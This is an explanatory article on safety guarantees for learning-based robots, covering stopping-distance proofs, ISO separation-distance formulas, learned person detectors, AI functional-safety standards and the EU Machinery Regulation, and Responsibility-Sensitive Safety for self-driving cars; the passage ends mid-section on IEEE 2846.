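# Standardised safety guarantees for learning-based robots: assumptions, prospects and limits

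## What a safety guarantee for a learning-based robot says

A learning-based robot gets part of its behaviour from data, such as recorded demonstrations, simulated practice or its own earlier runs. Some factory arms, warehouse carts, legged machines and driverless taxis work this way. A safety guarantee for such a robot is a claim that if certain conditions hold for the robot, its sensors, its surroundings and its data, it will not cause a specified harm, or will do so only with a stated probability. Roboticists have derived many such guarantees, mostly for one machine at a time. Buyers, insurers and regulators would benefit a good deal from a common form, because they could read every machine's guarantee in the same way. How far guarantees can be standardised depends mostly on the conditions they assume.

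### The loop and its learned parts

Every robot runs a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. Sensors measure the robot's body and its surroundings, software estimates where things are and picks an action, and motors carry the action out, which changes what the sensors measure next. A learned component is a part of this loop whose behaviour comes from training data rather than hand-written rules. For example, a learned detector might turn a camera image into "obstacle, two metres ahead", and a learned controller might turn that estimate into a steering command. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that the functions of the loop can also share one model. Vision–language–action models go far in this direction, taking in camera images and a written instruction and outputting robot actions.

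The loop makes it hard to trace a fault to one part. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may have been out of date, the grasp unsuitable or the motion late. A high score for the detector alone is therefore weak evidence that the robot is safe, and a useful guarantee has to cover the whole loop, including the hand-written parts and the floor under the wheels.

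### A robot in front of a wall

A wheeled robot driving towards a wall is about the simplest case with all the ingredients. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof, to show that such a robot never touches a stationary obstacle. The robot has to follow one rule. It may speed up only while its distance $d$ to the nearest obstacle satisfies

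$$d > \varepsilon v + \frac{a\varepsilon^2}{2} + \frac{(v + a\varepsilon)^2}{2b}$$

and otherwise it brakes or stays where it is. Here $v$ is its current speed, $b$ the weakest braking it can count on, $a$ its strongest acceleration and $\varepsilon$ the longest time between two decisions, counting the delays of sensors, computer and motors.

A robot that has just decided to accelerate may keep accelerating for $\varepsilon$ seconds before it decides again, and the first two terms give the distance it covers in that time. The last term is the braking distance. Stopping from speed $v$ takes $v^2/2b$, but by then the robot is faster by $a\varepsilon$, so it has to brake from $v + a\varepsilon$.

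At 1 m/s, with acceleration and braking of 1 m/s² and a delay of 0.05 seconds, the robot needs 0.61 m. Brakes twice as strong cut this to 0.33 m. *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014) treats a distance of this kind as a purchasing requirement, the minimum range that the obstacle sensors have to cover. The proof holds for any values of $a$, $b$ and $\varepsilon$, so it covers a whole family of robots, and each maker fills in the values.

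What the proof takes for granted fits in a short table.

| Subject | What the proof assumes | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The robot starts from rest, drives only forwards and knows its speed | Slipping wheels give a wrong speed reading |
| Acceleration | It never exceeds $a$ | A downhill ramp |
| Braking | The brakes always deliver at least $b$ | A wet floor or a heavy load |
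| Sensing | The robot has the true position of the wall's nearest point | A surface that the sensor misses |
| Delay | A new decision comes at least every $\varepsilon$ seconds | An overloaded computer |
| Obstacle | The wall stays still | The "wall" is a door, or a person |

If the floor is wet and the brakes deliver half of what the maker assumed, a robot that relied on the 0.61 m figure can hit the wall at about 0.74 m/s, roughly three quarters of its original speed. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply on this floor because its braking assumption is false. Sensing can also fail. Mobile robots commonly measure distance with laser scanners, and *GlassGuard* (2026) describes how these miss glass surfaces altogether when the beam passes through, reflects away or returns too weakly.

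Engineers can weaken some of these assumptions by requiring the robot to keep a larger distance from obstacles. Mitsch and colleagues also proved versions in which the robot knows its position only to within a fixed error, which is added to the required distance, and versions in which obstacles move. If an obstacle may approach at up to 1 m/s, the required distance rises from 0.61 m to 1.7 m. Every version still depends on an assumption that someone has to check, such as that the robot's estimate of its position is off by at most 10 cm.

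### From the model to the machine

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of 104 papers, supply a vocabulary for this gap. An *abstract guarantee*, written $\hat G$, is a safety property shown to hold of a model of the robot, $m$, and its design-time data, $x$, such as training sets and calibration logs. An *operational guarantee*, $G$, is the corresponding property of the real robot, $w$, in its real surroundings, $e$. An *assumption*, $A$, is a testable condition that must be true for the abstract guarantee to carry over to the real robot. With $u$ for the whole combination $(w, e, m, x)$, and $\hat G(m, x)$ short for "$\hat G$ is true of $m$ and $x$", the rule that links them is

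$$\hat G(m, x) \ \text{and}\ A(u) \ \Longrightarrow\ G(w, e).$$

This means that if the property holds for the model, and the assumptions hold for the model and the real machine taken together, then the property holds for the real machine. In the example of the robot and the wall, $m$ is the equations of motion, $x$ is the maker's brake measurements, $w$ is one particular cart and $e$ is the building it drives in. $\hat G$ is the theorem, $A$ is the table above, and $G$ is the result people care about, that this cart does not hit this wall.

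Li and colleagues included only testable assumptions in their survey. They left out statements such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably", because no observation could show them to be false. A false assumption removes the reason for trusting the robot, but it does not necessarily cause a crash. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports hardware runs in which the computed safety value briefly went negative, which the theory is meant to rule out. An extra physical margin prevented a collision while the software recovered.

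The implication also holds only if $A$ is complete. If the table above had omitted the row on sensing, every listed assumption could be true and the robot could still drive into a glass door. A theorem prover will catch a missing premise about the model, but it cannot detect that the model leaves out glass. This problem is arguably worst for robots that learn and work in open surroundings, where, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), designers cannot completely anticipate the conditions before deployment.

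Learned components add an assumption about data. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which data were gathered and those in which the robot operates. For example, a detector trained on plaster walls experiences distribution shift when the robot moves to a building with glass partitions. Li and colleagues use "no distribution shift" as their model assumption because it involves all four elements of $u$. It requires what the real robot observes in its surroundings to follow the same statistical distribution as the data behind the model. Statistical tests can show that this assumption is false. When it is false, error rates measured on the old data no longer support the guarantee.

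A maker can limit the exposure by declaring an *operational design domain*, the stated conditions (place, speed, weather, users) in which a system is meant to work. For the cart, these could be "dry indoor floors, opaque walls, at most 1 m/s". Official definitions already include this idea. Under the NIST (US standards institute) definition quoted in *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots* (Strawn and Sokol, 2023), an AI system should not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". Distribution shift can still occur inside the domain. For example, new lighting in the same dry corridor may be unlike anything in the training images.

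### Guarding a controller that nobody has verified

The stopping rule works no matter what method proposed the acceleration, even if it was a neural network. In much of the practical work on robots that learn, engineers therefore verify something simpler around the learned controller instead of the controller itself.

The simpler part protects the *safe set*, the states from which the robot can still avoid a specified harm. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, contrast it with the larger set of states in which the harm has not happened yet. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because it can no longer stop in time. For the wheeled robot, the safe set contains every state with $d > v^2/2b$, which at 1 m/s and 1 m/s² of braking means a distance of more than half a metre. Two robots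 facing the same wall can have different safe sets if their braking, $b$, differs.

A *safety filter* passes on the main controller's commands and changes only those that would take the robot out of the safe set. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares filters by the states in which they leave commands unchanged. For the same guarantee, a filter with more such states interferes less with the robot's work. A *fallback controller* is a simpler controller that takes over when a monitor flags the learned one as unsafe. For the robot at the wall, a fallback controller that applies full braking would be enough.

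The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have such a system, with a human pilot in place of the learned controller. Hobbs and colleagues recount that in May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The automatic system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Such systems are attractive for machine learning because engineers need not repeat the verification when the main controller changes, and a learned controller may change with every round of training.

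Stopping is not always safe. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes fallbacks that must bring a vehicle to a "minimal-risk condition" within a finite time while keeping it safe on the way, and warns that the handover between systems adds its own failure modes. A filter also depends on what the robot perceives. If a learned detector misses a wall, the filter bases its calculation on the wrong distance. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) addresses part of this problem by keeping a fallback plan ready in case perception errors exceed a set bound. Much of the theory leaves the problem out. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review of learning methods with safety guarantees, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) assume direct, if noisy, measurements of the robot's state throughout.

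### Never, rarely, or no worse than before

Guarantees differ in their claims as well as their assumptions. A *worst-case* claim is that the harm never happens as long as the disturbance stays within a bound. Brunke and colleagues write it as $c(x_k, u_k, w_k) \le 0$ at every time step $k$, where $x_k$ is the robot's state, $u_k$ its command, $w_k$ the disturbance and $c$ a function that turns positive when the robot breaks a safety constraint. The *disturbance bound* is the largest difference between modelled and real motion that the guarantee covers. The theorem about the wall is a claim of this form. If an engineer estimated the bound from measurements, it may be too small, because a larger disturbance may not have occurred yet.

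A *probabilistic* claim is that the harm happens with at most a stated probability, or $\Pr(c \le 0) \ge p$ in the same notation. The probability means little unless one knows whether it applies to a step, an hour or some other unit. If a robot decides 20 times a second, stays within its constraint with probability 0.999 at each step, and the steps are independent, it has about a 30% chance of getting through a minute without a violation. Commercial aviation uses a probability of one in a billion for "extremely improbable" failures, a figure that Hobbs and colleagues relate to flight hours.

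When a learned component is part of the proof, chance enters twice, because the data could have come out differently too. Li and colleagues recommend stating both:

$$\Pr_{\mathcal D}\big[\Pr_{\Omega}[\text{guarantee}] \ge 1-\alpha\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

The inner probability is over runs of the robot, $\Omega$, and the outer probability is over the data collected, $\mathcal D$. Take $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, and suppose engineers set the cart's stopping margin from a series of trial stops. If they repeated the series many times, at least 95% of the margins would be good enough for at least 999 runs in 1,000. The other margins might be worse, and the engineers couldn't tell from the data which kind they had.

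A *comparative* claim is that the robot does no worse than a reference, for example that the cart hits walls no more often per kilometre than the hand-driven cart it replaces. Such a claim doesn't require equations of motion, so it suits robots that are too complicated to model. For a fair comparison, the reference must be measured on similar routes. Even if the claim is true on average, the robot can be much worse than the reference in one corridor.

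Many learning methods offer less than any of these. They penalise constraint violations during training, so the robot tends to avoid them. This may well make the robot safer, but it does not guarantee safety. Brunke and colleagues class this as their lowest level of safety, at which constraint satisfaction is only "encouraged".

### What a standard can fix

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets down agreed terms, requirements or test methods. Its use is voluntary unless a law or contract says otherwise. Standards for machinery already separate what is common to all machines from what is peculiar to one. ANSI's *ISO Type A-B-C Structure for Machinery Standards* explains the scheme, which comes from ISO, the international standards organisation:

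- *Type A* standards give basic concepts and design principles for all machinery. ISO 12100, on risk assessment and risk reduction, is the main one.
- *Type B* standards deal with one safety aspect (B1), such as safety distances or noise, or one kind of safeguard (B2), such as two-hand controls, across many kinds of machine.
- *Type C* standards set detailed requirements for a particular machine or group of machines. ISO 10218, for industrial robots, is an example.

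A type C standard covers a particular kind of machine and takes precedence where it deviates from more general standards. Standards are revised slowly. Packaging World's *Top 10 Articles of 2025, #9* reports that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 was the first major one since 2011 and took nearly eight years. The current ISO 12100 dates from 2010, and IBF Solutions, a consultancy, reports that a third draft of its successor came out in August 2026. Standards can also carry legal weight. In January 2025 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards to support the EU's new Machinery Regulation.

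A *standardised guarantee*, then, could be any of several things, because a standard might fix four different parts of a guarantee in common for many systems:

- **The form of the claim.** Every maker of wheeled robots could promise that the robot never touches a stationary obstacle, in those terms.
- **The list of assumptions.** Every maker could have to address speed, acceleration, braking, sensing, delay and obstacles, as in the table above.
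- **The numerical values.** A standard could prescribe 1 m/s² of braking, or 0.05 seconds of delay, for every cart.
- **The evidence.** Makers could have to show by the same tests that the assumptions hold.

Some of the evidence for driverless industrial vehicles is already standardised. The standards body ASTM (2023) refers to an existing test in which the vehicle must detect standard test pieces beyond its minimum stopping distance, at 50% and at 100% of its rated speed. This test checks the sensing assumption at the distances that matter for the stopping proof. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Grid-Video Obstacle Measurement* measures how much kinetic energy the vehicle loses when an object appears close to it, a situation that the proof excludes.

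Agreeing on one of the four parts does not settle the others. The same formula for the wall works equally well for a warehouse cart and a hospital robot, but their brakes, floors and passers-by have little in common. The following sections cover seven robots, from a factory arm to a fleet of taxis, and which of the four parts each could share with other machines.

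## A factory arm that slows when people approach

Factory robot arms traditionally work behind fences. In many newer cells, a laser scanner near the floor monitors the area around the arm instead. The arm runs at full speed while the area is empty, slows as someone approaches and stops if they come too close. Engineers call this *speed and separation monitoring*, and the minimum separation is the *protective separation distance*. ISO defines it in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share space with people, as the shortest permissible distance between a moving, hazardous part of the robot and any person in the shared workspace.

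This is probably the closest thing to a standardised guarantee robots already have. The claim has the same form in every cell: the arm will have stopped by the time a person could reach it. Someone can still walk into a stationary arm. As with the robot and the wall, the rule works whether a programmer or a neural network chose the arm's movements.

### The distance, term by term

The rule began with machines that stay in one place. ISO 13855 is a type B standard on where to put safeguards such as light curtains, rows of beams that stop a machine when a hand interrupts them. A guide from a maker of safety equipment, Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, gives the main formula of the 2024 edition as

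$$S = K\,T + D_{DS} + Z.$$

Here $K$ is the speed of the approaching person, and $T$ is the time the arm takes to stop after the beam is interrupted. $D_{DS}$ allows for how far someone can reach past the safeguard, and $Z$ covers factors such as measurement error and fading brakes.

That is enough for a press, but an arm can move towards a person who is walking towards it. ISO/TS 15066 therefore adds the robot's own motion. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, a study of how to tell people from machines in such cells, reproduces the formula as

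$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

If the person and the arm each keep a constant speed until the arm starts to brake, the terms are as follows:

- $S_h = v_h(T_r + T_s)$ is how far the person walks, at speed $v_h$, during the reaction time $T_r$ and the stopping time $T_s$.
- $S_r = v_r T_r$ is how far the arm travels, at speed $v_r$, before it begins to brake.
- $S_s$ is the arm's braking distance.
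- $C$ is the intrusion distance, which is how far a hand or foot can get into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ are the uncertainties in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Take a person walking at 1.6 m/s and an arm moving at 1.0 m/s. The arm reacts in 0.1 s and then needs 0.3 s and 0.15 m to stop. With 0.2 m for intrusion and uncertainty together,

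$$S_p = 1.6 \times 0.4 + 1.0 \times 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09 \text{ m}.$$

The person's walking accounts for 0.64 m of this. An arm that has already slowed to 0.25 m/s stops sooner, and with equally strong braking it needs only 0.51 m. A cell can therefore let the arm keep working at reduced speed while someone is fairly near.

The formula is now part of a full standard. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, explain that the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 did not deal with collaborative robots and that the 2016 specification filled the gap. ISO (2025) then incorporated most of the specification into ISO 10218-2, the type C standard for robot cells. The annex on separation distance is normative, so a cell must follow it to comply, while the annex on how hard a robot may press or strike a person is only informative.

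ISO 13855 also gained a clause on speed and separation control (ISO, 2024), and Pilz describes a new term for the movement of the hazard itself. For an arm that is not speeding up, this term is $v_0T - \tfrac{1}{2}d\,t_m^2$, where $v_0$ is its starting speed, $d$ its deceleration and $t_m$ its braking time. In the example, the term is 0.25 m, which equals the sum of $S_r$ and $S_s$. The general standard and the robot standard now use more or less the same arithmetic.

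### Which numbers come from the standard

Each term in the formula is also an assumption that has to hold in the cell. The standards supply some of the values, and the integrator, the company that builds the cell around the arm, has to find the others.

| Quantity | What the standards fix | What the integrator supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Person's speed | 1.6 m/s for walking, 2.0 m/s for a reaching arm at short range | Nothing |
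| Reaction and stopping time | The method: a calculation, or the highest of ten measurements | The value for this arm, load and speed |
| Braking distance | That the distance must include it | The value for this arm, load and speed |
| Intrusion distance | A formula for flat sensing fields | The sensor's resolution and mounting |
| Position uncertainty | That the distance must include it | The values for this sensor and this arm |

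The walking speed comes from ISO 13855 and applies to arms, presses and anything else behind a light curtain, so nobody has to justify it again for each new cell. It is still an assumption, and it is false for a person running at 3 m/s. That person covers 1.2 m in 0.4 s, so the distance in the example is 0.56 m too short. ISO limits this problem by restricting the ISO 10218 series to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and where the people present are working adults. This restriction is effectively an operational design domain. A speed of 1.6 m/s would be a poor choice outside it, for example in a school corridor.

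The integrator's numbers can also be wrong for more ordinary reasons. If the arm picks up a heavier part and takes 0.5 s and 0.25 m to stop, the required distance rises to 1.51 m, which is 42 cm more than the 1.09 m the cell was set up for. Even with the right load, ten measurements may miss longer stops. If all stops vary in the same random way, the eleventh has a 1 in 11 chance of being longer than the first ten. The supplement $Z$ in ISO 13855 can cover some of this.

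The 2010 edition of ISO 13855 gives the intrusion distance in millimetres as $C = 8(d - 14)$, where $d$ is the size of object that the sensor can detect. A sensor with a resolution of 30 mm adds 128 mm. COVR's test protocol *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021) notes that $C$ also depends on the sensor's position and angle, so two cells with the same scanner can need different values.

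A distance that is correct for one cell may suit another badly. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, studied two working cells in different companies, using an equivalent formula and the same 1.6 m/s. A large zone lets the arm move fast, but passers-by keep walking into it and stopping the arm. A small zone causes fewer stops but forces the arm to move more slowly or brake harder. The amount of passing traffic differed noticeably between the two cells, and the researchers concluded that a good configuration for one does not readily transfer to another. All these cells therefore share the form of the claim, the list of assumptions and the 1.6 m/s figure, but the rest is specific to each cell.

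ISO omits the term "collaborative robot" from ISO 10218-2 on the grounds that only the application, meaning the arm with its tool, workpiece and task, can be validated as collaborative.

### How often the stop may fail

The distance is useless if the scanner is broken or the brakes do not engage. In *functional safety*, the branch of engineering that deals with such failures, engineers grade each safety function by how rarely it fails dangerously. The common scale for machinery, ISO 13849-1, has five performance levels, from PL a to PL e. On average, a function at PL d has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, while PL b allows up to ten.

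The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required PL d in "category 3", meaning that no single fault may disable the safety function. In practice, this usually takes two channels that check each other. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the robot control maker KEBA, explains that category 3 is no longer compulsory if the probability of failure is low enough. The required level also now depends more on the risk. *More safety for humans and machines*, published by the scanner manufacturer SICK, says that the new edition sets a level for each safety function, whereas the old one often required PL d for all of them. IBF Solutions adds that very weak robots form a separate class, for which PL b is usually enough.

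An engineer can show by calculation that a scanner reaches PL d, without waiting a million hours. The calculation uses the known failure rates of the scanner's parts and takes account of self-tests that catch many faults and a second channel that covers faults in the first. It suits hardware that wears out or breaks at random, but reveals little about equipment that works exactly as built and still gives the wrong answer, which is how neural networks typically fail.

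### A learned detector in place of the scanner

A laser scanner reacts to anything in its field, including a pallet. A camera with a learned detector can tell people from pallets and locate a hand or a head, so the arm would slow down less often. The first drawback is delay. If the network adds 0.2 s to the reaction time in the earlier example, the person walks another 0.32 m and the arm moves another 0.2 m before braking. The required distance rises from 1.09 m to 1.61 m. If there is no room for that, the arm has to slow from 1.0 m/s to about 0.48 m/s.

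Bricher and Müller measured such delays for four kinds of detector in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (2025). A depth camera watched a person working beside an arm that was tightening screws on an engine block. When the person came too near, the arm slowed to between 0.05 and 0.2 m/s, depending on which part of the body was closest. At those speeds a collision should stay within the force and pressure limits of ISO/TS 15066, so the arm did not have to stop, and the researchers left out the braking term.

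| Method | Longest delay | Distance walked in that time | Depth error | Time per work cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the person | 0.37 s | 0.59 m | 0.40 m | 24.8 s |
| Outline of the person | 0.56 s | 0.89 m | 0.33 m | 25.6 s |
| Position of the joints | 0.31 s | 0.49 m | 0.21 m | 22.8 s |
| Outline of each body part | 0.81 s | 1.30 m | 0.15 m | 22.8 s |
| Laser scanner, for comparison | | | | 27.0 s |

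All four were faster than the scanner over a work cycle, the best by more than 15%. The safety margins behind these times are less reliable than they look, because Bricher and Müller calculated the position error from mean offsets and standard deviations, which individual errors can easily exceed. They also tested only one person on one task, and they present the work as a feasibility study of a system that should not yet be deployed.

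The formula for $S_p$ can account for delay and position error, but not for a person the sensor misses, because every term adds distance around a measured position and a missed person has no measured position.

A larger margin does not help if the detector misses a person entirely, because that person can walk right up to the arm while it is moving at full speed. It can help with a very short miss, which acts like extra delay. At 30 images a second, each missed image uses up about 9 cm of the margin in the example, and six in a row add up to the 0.2 s delay already considered.

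For this reason, the miss rate per image, which detector tests usually measure, is a poor guide to safety. Two detectors might each miss a person in 1% of images. The first misses at random, so with someone always in view, a run of six misses starts about once in nine million hours, which would satisfy PL d. The second detects most people perfectly but misses the person throughout 1% of approaches, perhaps because the person is crouching. If people approach ten times an hour, the arm with the second detector fails to slow once every ten hours, which is 100,000 times more often than PL d allows.

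If a real detector misses a crouching person in one image, it is likely to miss them in the next, since the two images are nearly identical. Bricher and Müller counted failed detections across standing, sitting and moving scenes. The method that locates joints had trouble with partly hidden body parts, and with outstretched arms when the person sat far from the camera. They report that in certain poses, recognition did not find a human body at all. They collected about 1,000 samples per measurement and body part, over three minutes. Even 1,000 independent samples without a miss would only show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 0.3%.

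Testing alone can hardly close the gap. To show with 95% confidence that failures occur less than once per million hours, a maker needs about three million hours of operation without a failure. Ten cells running day and night would take 34 years, and retraining the network could mean starting again. Adding a second copy of the network would not help much, because it would miss the same crouching person, so a different kind of sensor would be more useful.

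Design choices can make missed detections worse. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring RAS operation*, guidance for robot cells from a University of York programme, describe an overhead camera whose network labels people and robots. They suggest discarding any detection below 80% confidence. This reduces false alarms, but a person detected at 79% is ignored. The guidance also widens the box around each detected object by up to 15 cm to allow for camera calibration errors, but this does not help a person whose detection was missed or discarded. Wang and colleagues expect later images to make up for a miss in one image, which is true of the first detector above but not the second. They warn that the approach is not certified for industrial use and should not be a cell's only safety system.

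Bajrami and colleagues used a learned detector in a way that avoids the problem. Their camera recorded where people went over several shifts, and software used the recordings to suggest a better size for the scanner's protective zone. In the cell they describe in most detail, the software suggested reducing the distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, which still satisfied the formula. A safety engineer reviewed each suggestion, and the scanner still triggered the stops. If the camera missed people, the zone might be inconvenient, but it would still be large enough for the arm's speed. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells. The companies would not have accepted the camera on any other terms, and the researchers could not recruit a third company, partly because firms were reluctant to reopen a safety concept that had already passed acceptance testing.

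### What the standards offer for AI in a safety function

The main international document on the subject is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024). It distinguishes three uses of AI, which the factory arm can illustrate. A learned person detector that triggers the stop is AI inside a safety function. A scanner that guards an arm run by a learned controller is a conventional safety function around AI. The camera that helped choose the zone is close to the third use, AI as a tool for designing safety functions. TR 5469 also sorts AI technology by whether existing functional-safety standards can cover it fully, with additional measures, or not at all. Because it is a technical report, it describes risks and methods but sets no requirements for makers to meet.

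Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is meant to supply the requirements in Part 1, with guidance in Part 2 and worked examples in Part 3. The German project entry for Part 1, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, lists the same three uses and specifies that engineers are to use Part 1 alongside existing functional-safety standards. A detector would therefore probably still need a performance level, with TS 22440 adding rules for the learned part. The series is unfinished. ISO/IEC's latest entry for Part 3 shows a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

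Machinery standards have so far mostly not covered protective devices that use machine learning. A technical report from the European standards committee (CEN, 2022) covers machine learning in machinery but excludes safety systems that use AI, such as safety-related sensors. ISO 10218-2 has detailed clauses on protective devices but none specifically on learned ones.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

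Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery applies from 20 January 2027, and that changes to the timetable of the EU's AI Act do not postpone it. Makers of most machinery can assess their own products and declare them compliant. For a short list of products in Part A of the Regulation's Annex I, a notified body (an independent organisation that a member state has approved for the task) must take part in the assessment. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in.

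The Regulation also prohibits control systems with self-evolving behaviour from making a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, a requirement that resembles a safety filter's job. It must always be possible to correct such a machine. Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and these data must be kept for a year. None of these requirements specifies a permissible miss rate.

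It is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a network that a maker trains once and then freezes. On a narrow reading, only a detector that keeps learning in the factory would need the outside assessment. The distinction matters little to the person approaching the arm, because a frozen network can also miss a crouching worker and will repeat that error every time.

A maker would normally show compliance through *harmonised standards*, European standards that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. There appears to be no harmonised standard for self-evolving safety components. CEN's *EN ISO 10218-2* (2025), the European edition of the robot-cell standard, has the kind of annex that links a standard to EU law, but that alone does not make it harmonised, and the text deals with conventional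 safeguards. TS 22440 will be a technical specification, which would not create the presumption on its own. Le Fil Robotique describes a similar gap for walking robots.

Products in Part A would still need a notified body even with a harmonised standard, but the standard would give the maker and the assessor an agreed test, such as how many people a detector must find and in which poses. At present they have to work that out for each product, whereas the integrator of a scanner-guarded arm can look up the walking speed and measure how quickly the arm brakes.

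## A car that keeps a provably safe following distance

The maker of a self-driving car cannot test the brakes of the other cars it must keep its distance from, or instruct their drivers. Any guarantee against collisions on the road therefore has to rest on assumptions about how those cars brake and how their drivers behave. The builder of a robot cell, by contrast, can measure how quickly the arm brakes and look up how fast people walk.

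Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of such assumptions called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). The three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and wanted minimum safety requirements for every self-driving car. *ScenePilot* (2026) still describes RSS as widely adopted.

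Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues could not promise that the car would never be in an accident. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot avoid a crash if the cars beside it swerve into it, and only staying parked would remove that risk. They also rejected proving safety by mileage, for much the same reason that testing alone can hardly qualify a learned detector. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and showing that a car is a thousand times better would take roughly 30 billion miles of driving. They settled for the claim that the car never causes an accident and makes up for reasonable mistakes by others. This is weaker than the claim made for the factory arm, since a passenger can still be hurt in a crash that someone else caused.

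RSS starts from five rules that most drivers would recognise:

1. Do not run into the car ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way if others fail to give it.
4. Take care where the view is blocked.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

### The distance and its derivation

Take two cars in a single lane. The worst case that RSS considers is that the lead car brakes as hard as it can just as the follower is speeding up. The follower goes on accelerating for its response time, $\rho$, and then brakes to a stop. The cars do not touch if the gap at the start is more than

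$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} \right]_+ .$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $a$ is the rear car's maximum acceleration. The rear car can always brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder, and the front car is assumed to brake no harder than $b_{\max}$. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

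The first three terms are the stopping rule for the robot at the wall, with $\rho$ in place of $\varepsilon$. The last term is the lead car's braking distance, which the follower can subtract because the lead car, unlike a wall, keeps moving forwards while it brakes.

If the follower brakes less hard than the lead car, the lead car is the slower one after their speeds become equal, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. The cars are assumed to be apart at the start, so it is enough to require that they are also apart once stopped, which gives the formula.

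Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The follower responds in 1 s, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the lead car brakes at up to 8 m/s². Then

$$d_{\min} = 20 + 1 + \frac{22^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} = 20 + 1 + 60.5 - 25 = 56.5 \text{ m}.$$

The two-second rule would give a gap of 40 m. If the follower can brake at only 2 m/s², its braking distance doubles to 121 m and it needs a gap of 117 m.

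### Why no collision follows

The formula covers one braking episode. To cover a whole journey, RSS defines a gap below $d_{\min}$ as *dangerous* and prescribes a *proper response*. For the first $\rho$ seconds, the follower may do anything except accelerate harder than $a$. It must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A stopped car must not start moving while the gap is dangerous.

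The proof is by induction. The journey begins with a safe gap, because the car may not set off otherwise. Suppose the gap is safe at some later time. If it stays safe for the rest of the journey, there is no collision, since two cars cannot touch without first being dangerously close. If it becomes dangerous, the gap equals $d_{\min}$ at that moment and the follower starts its proper response. The formula then rules out a collision until the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped. If the follower has stopped, it waits for a safe gap. In both cases the gap becomes safe again, and the argument repeats.

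So far, the lead car only has to avoid reversing or braking harder than $b_{\max}$. With several lanes, other drivers have to do more. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly define a safe sideways distance and call a situation dangerous only if two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The cars must then respond in whichever direction became unsafe last. For example, if a car drifts towards a neighbour that is already alongside, it has to stop drifting, but neither car has to brake. The researchers prove that if all cars on such a road always respond properly, no two of them collide.

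In traffic, each nearby car sets an upper limit on a car's acceleration, and the car must keep to the lowest of these limits. This works only because the rules never require a car to speed up. If a car had to accelerate away from another approaching fast from behind, that requirement could conflict with the need to brake for the car in front.

As with the robot at the wall, the guarantee doesn't depend on how the car chooses its manoeuvres. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction to the logic of RSS, Hasuo (2022) suggests pairing a planner that may contain neural networks with a fallback controller that brakes when the gap is about to become unsafe. Hasuo also points out that researchers have to prove a separate rule for each kind of situation, such as following, merging or crossing, and that there are a huge number of such situations. In a situation without a rule, the car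 relies on the planner's best effort, with no guarantee of safety.

### What IEEE 2846 fixes

RSS leaves the values of $\rho$, $a$, $b_{\min}$ and $b_{\max}$ open. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that regulation should set them, because they determine what each driver may expect of the others. A very high $b_{\max}$ makes the guarantee more likely to hold but also makes the car drive too cautiously. In the extreme case, the follower treats every car ahead as if it were stationary, and the gap in the example grows to 81.5 m.

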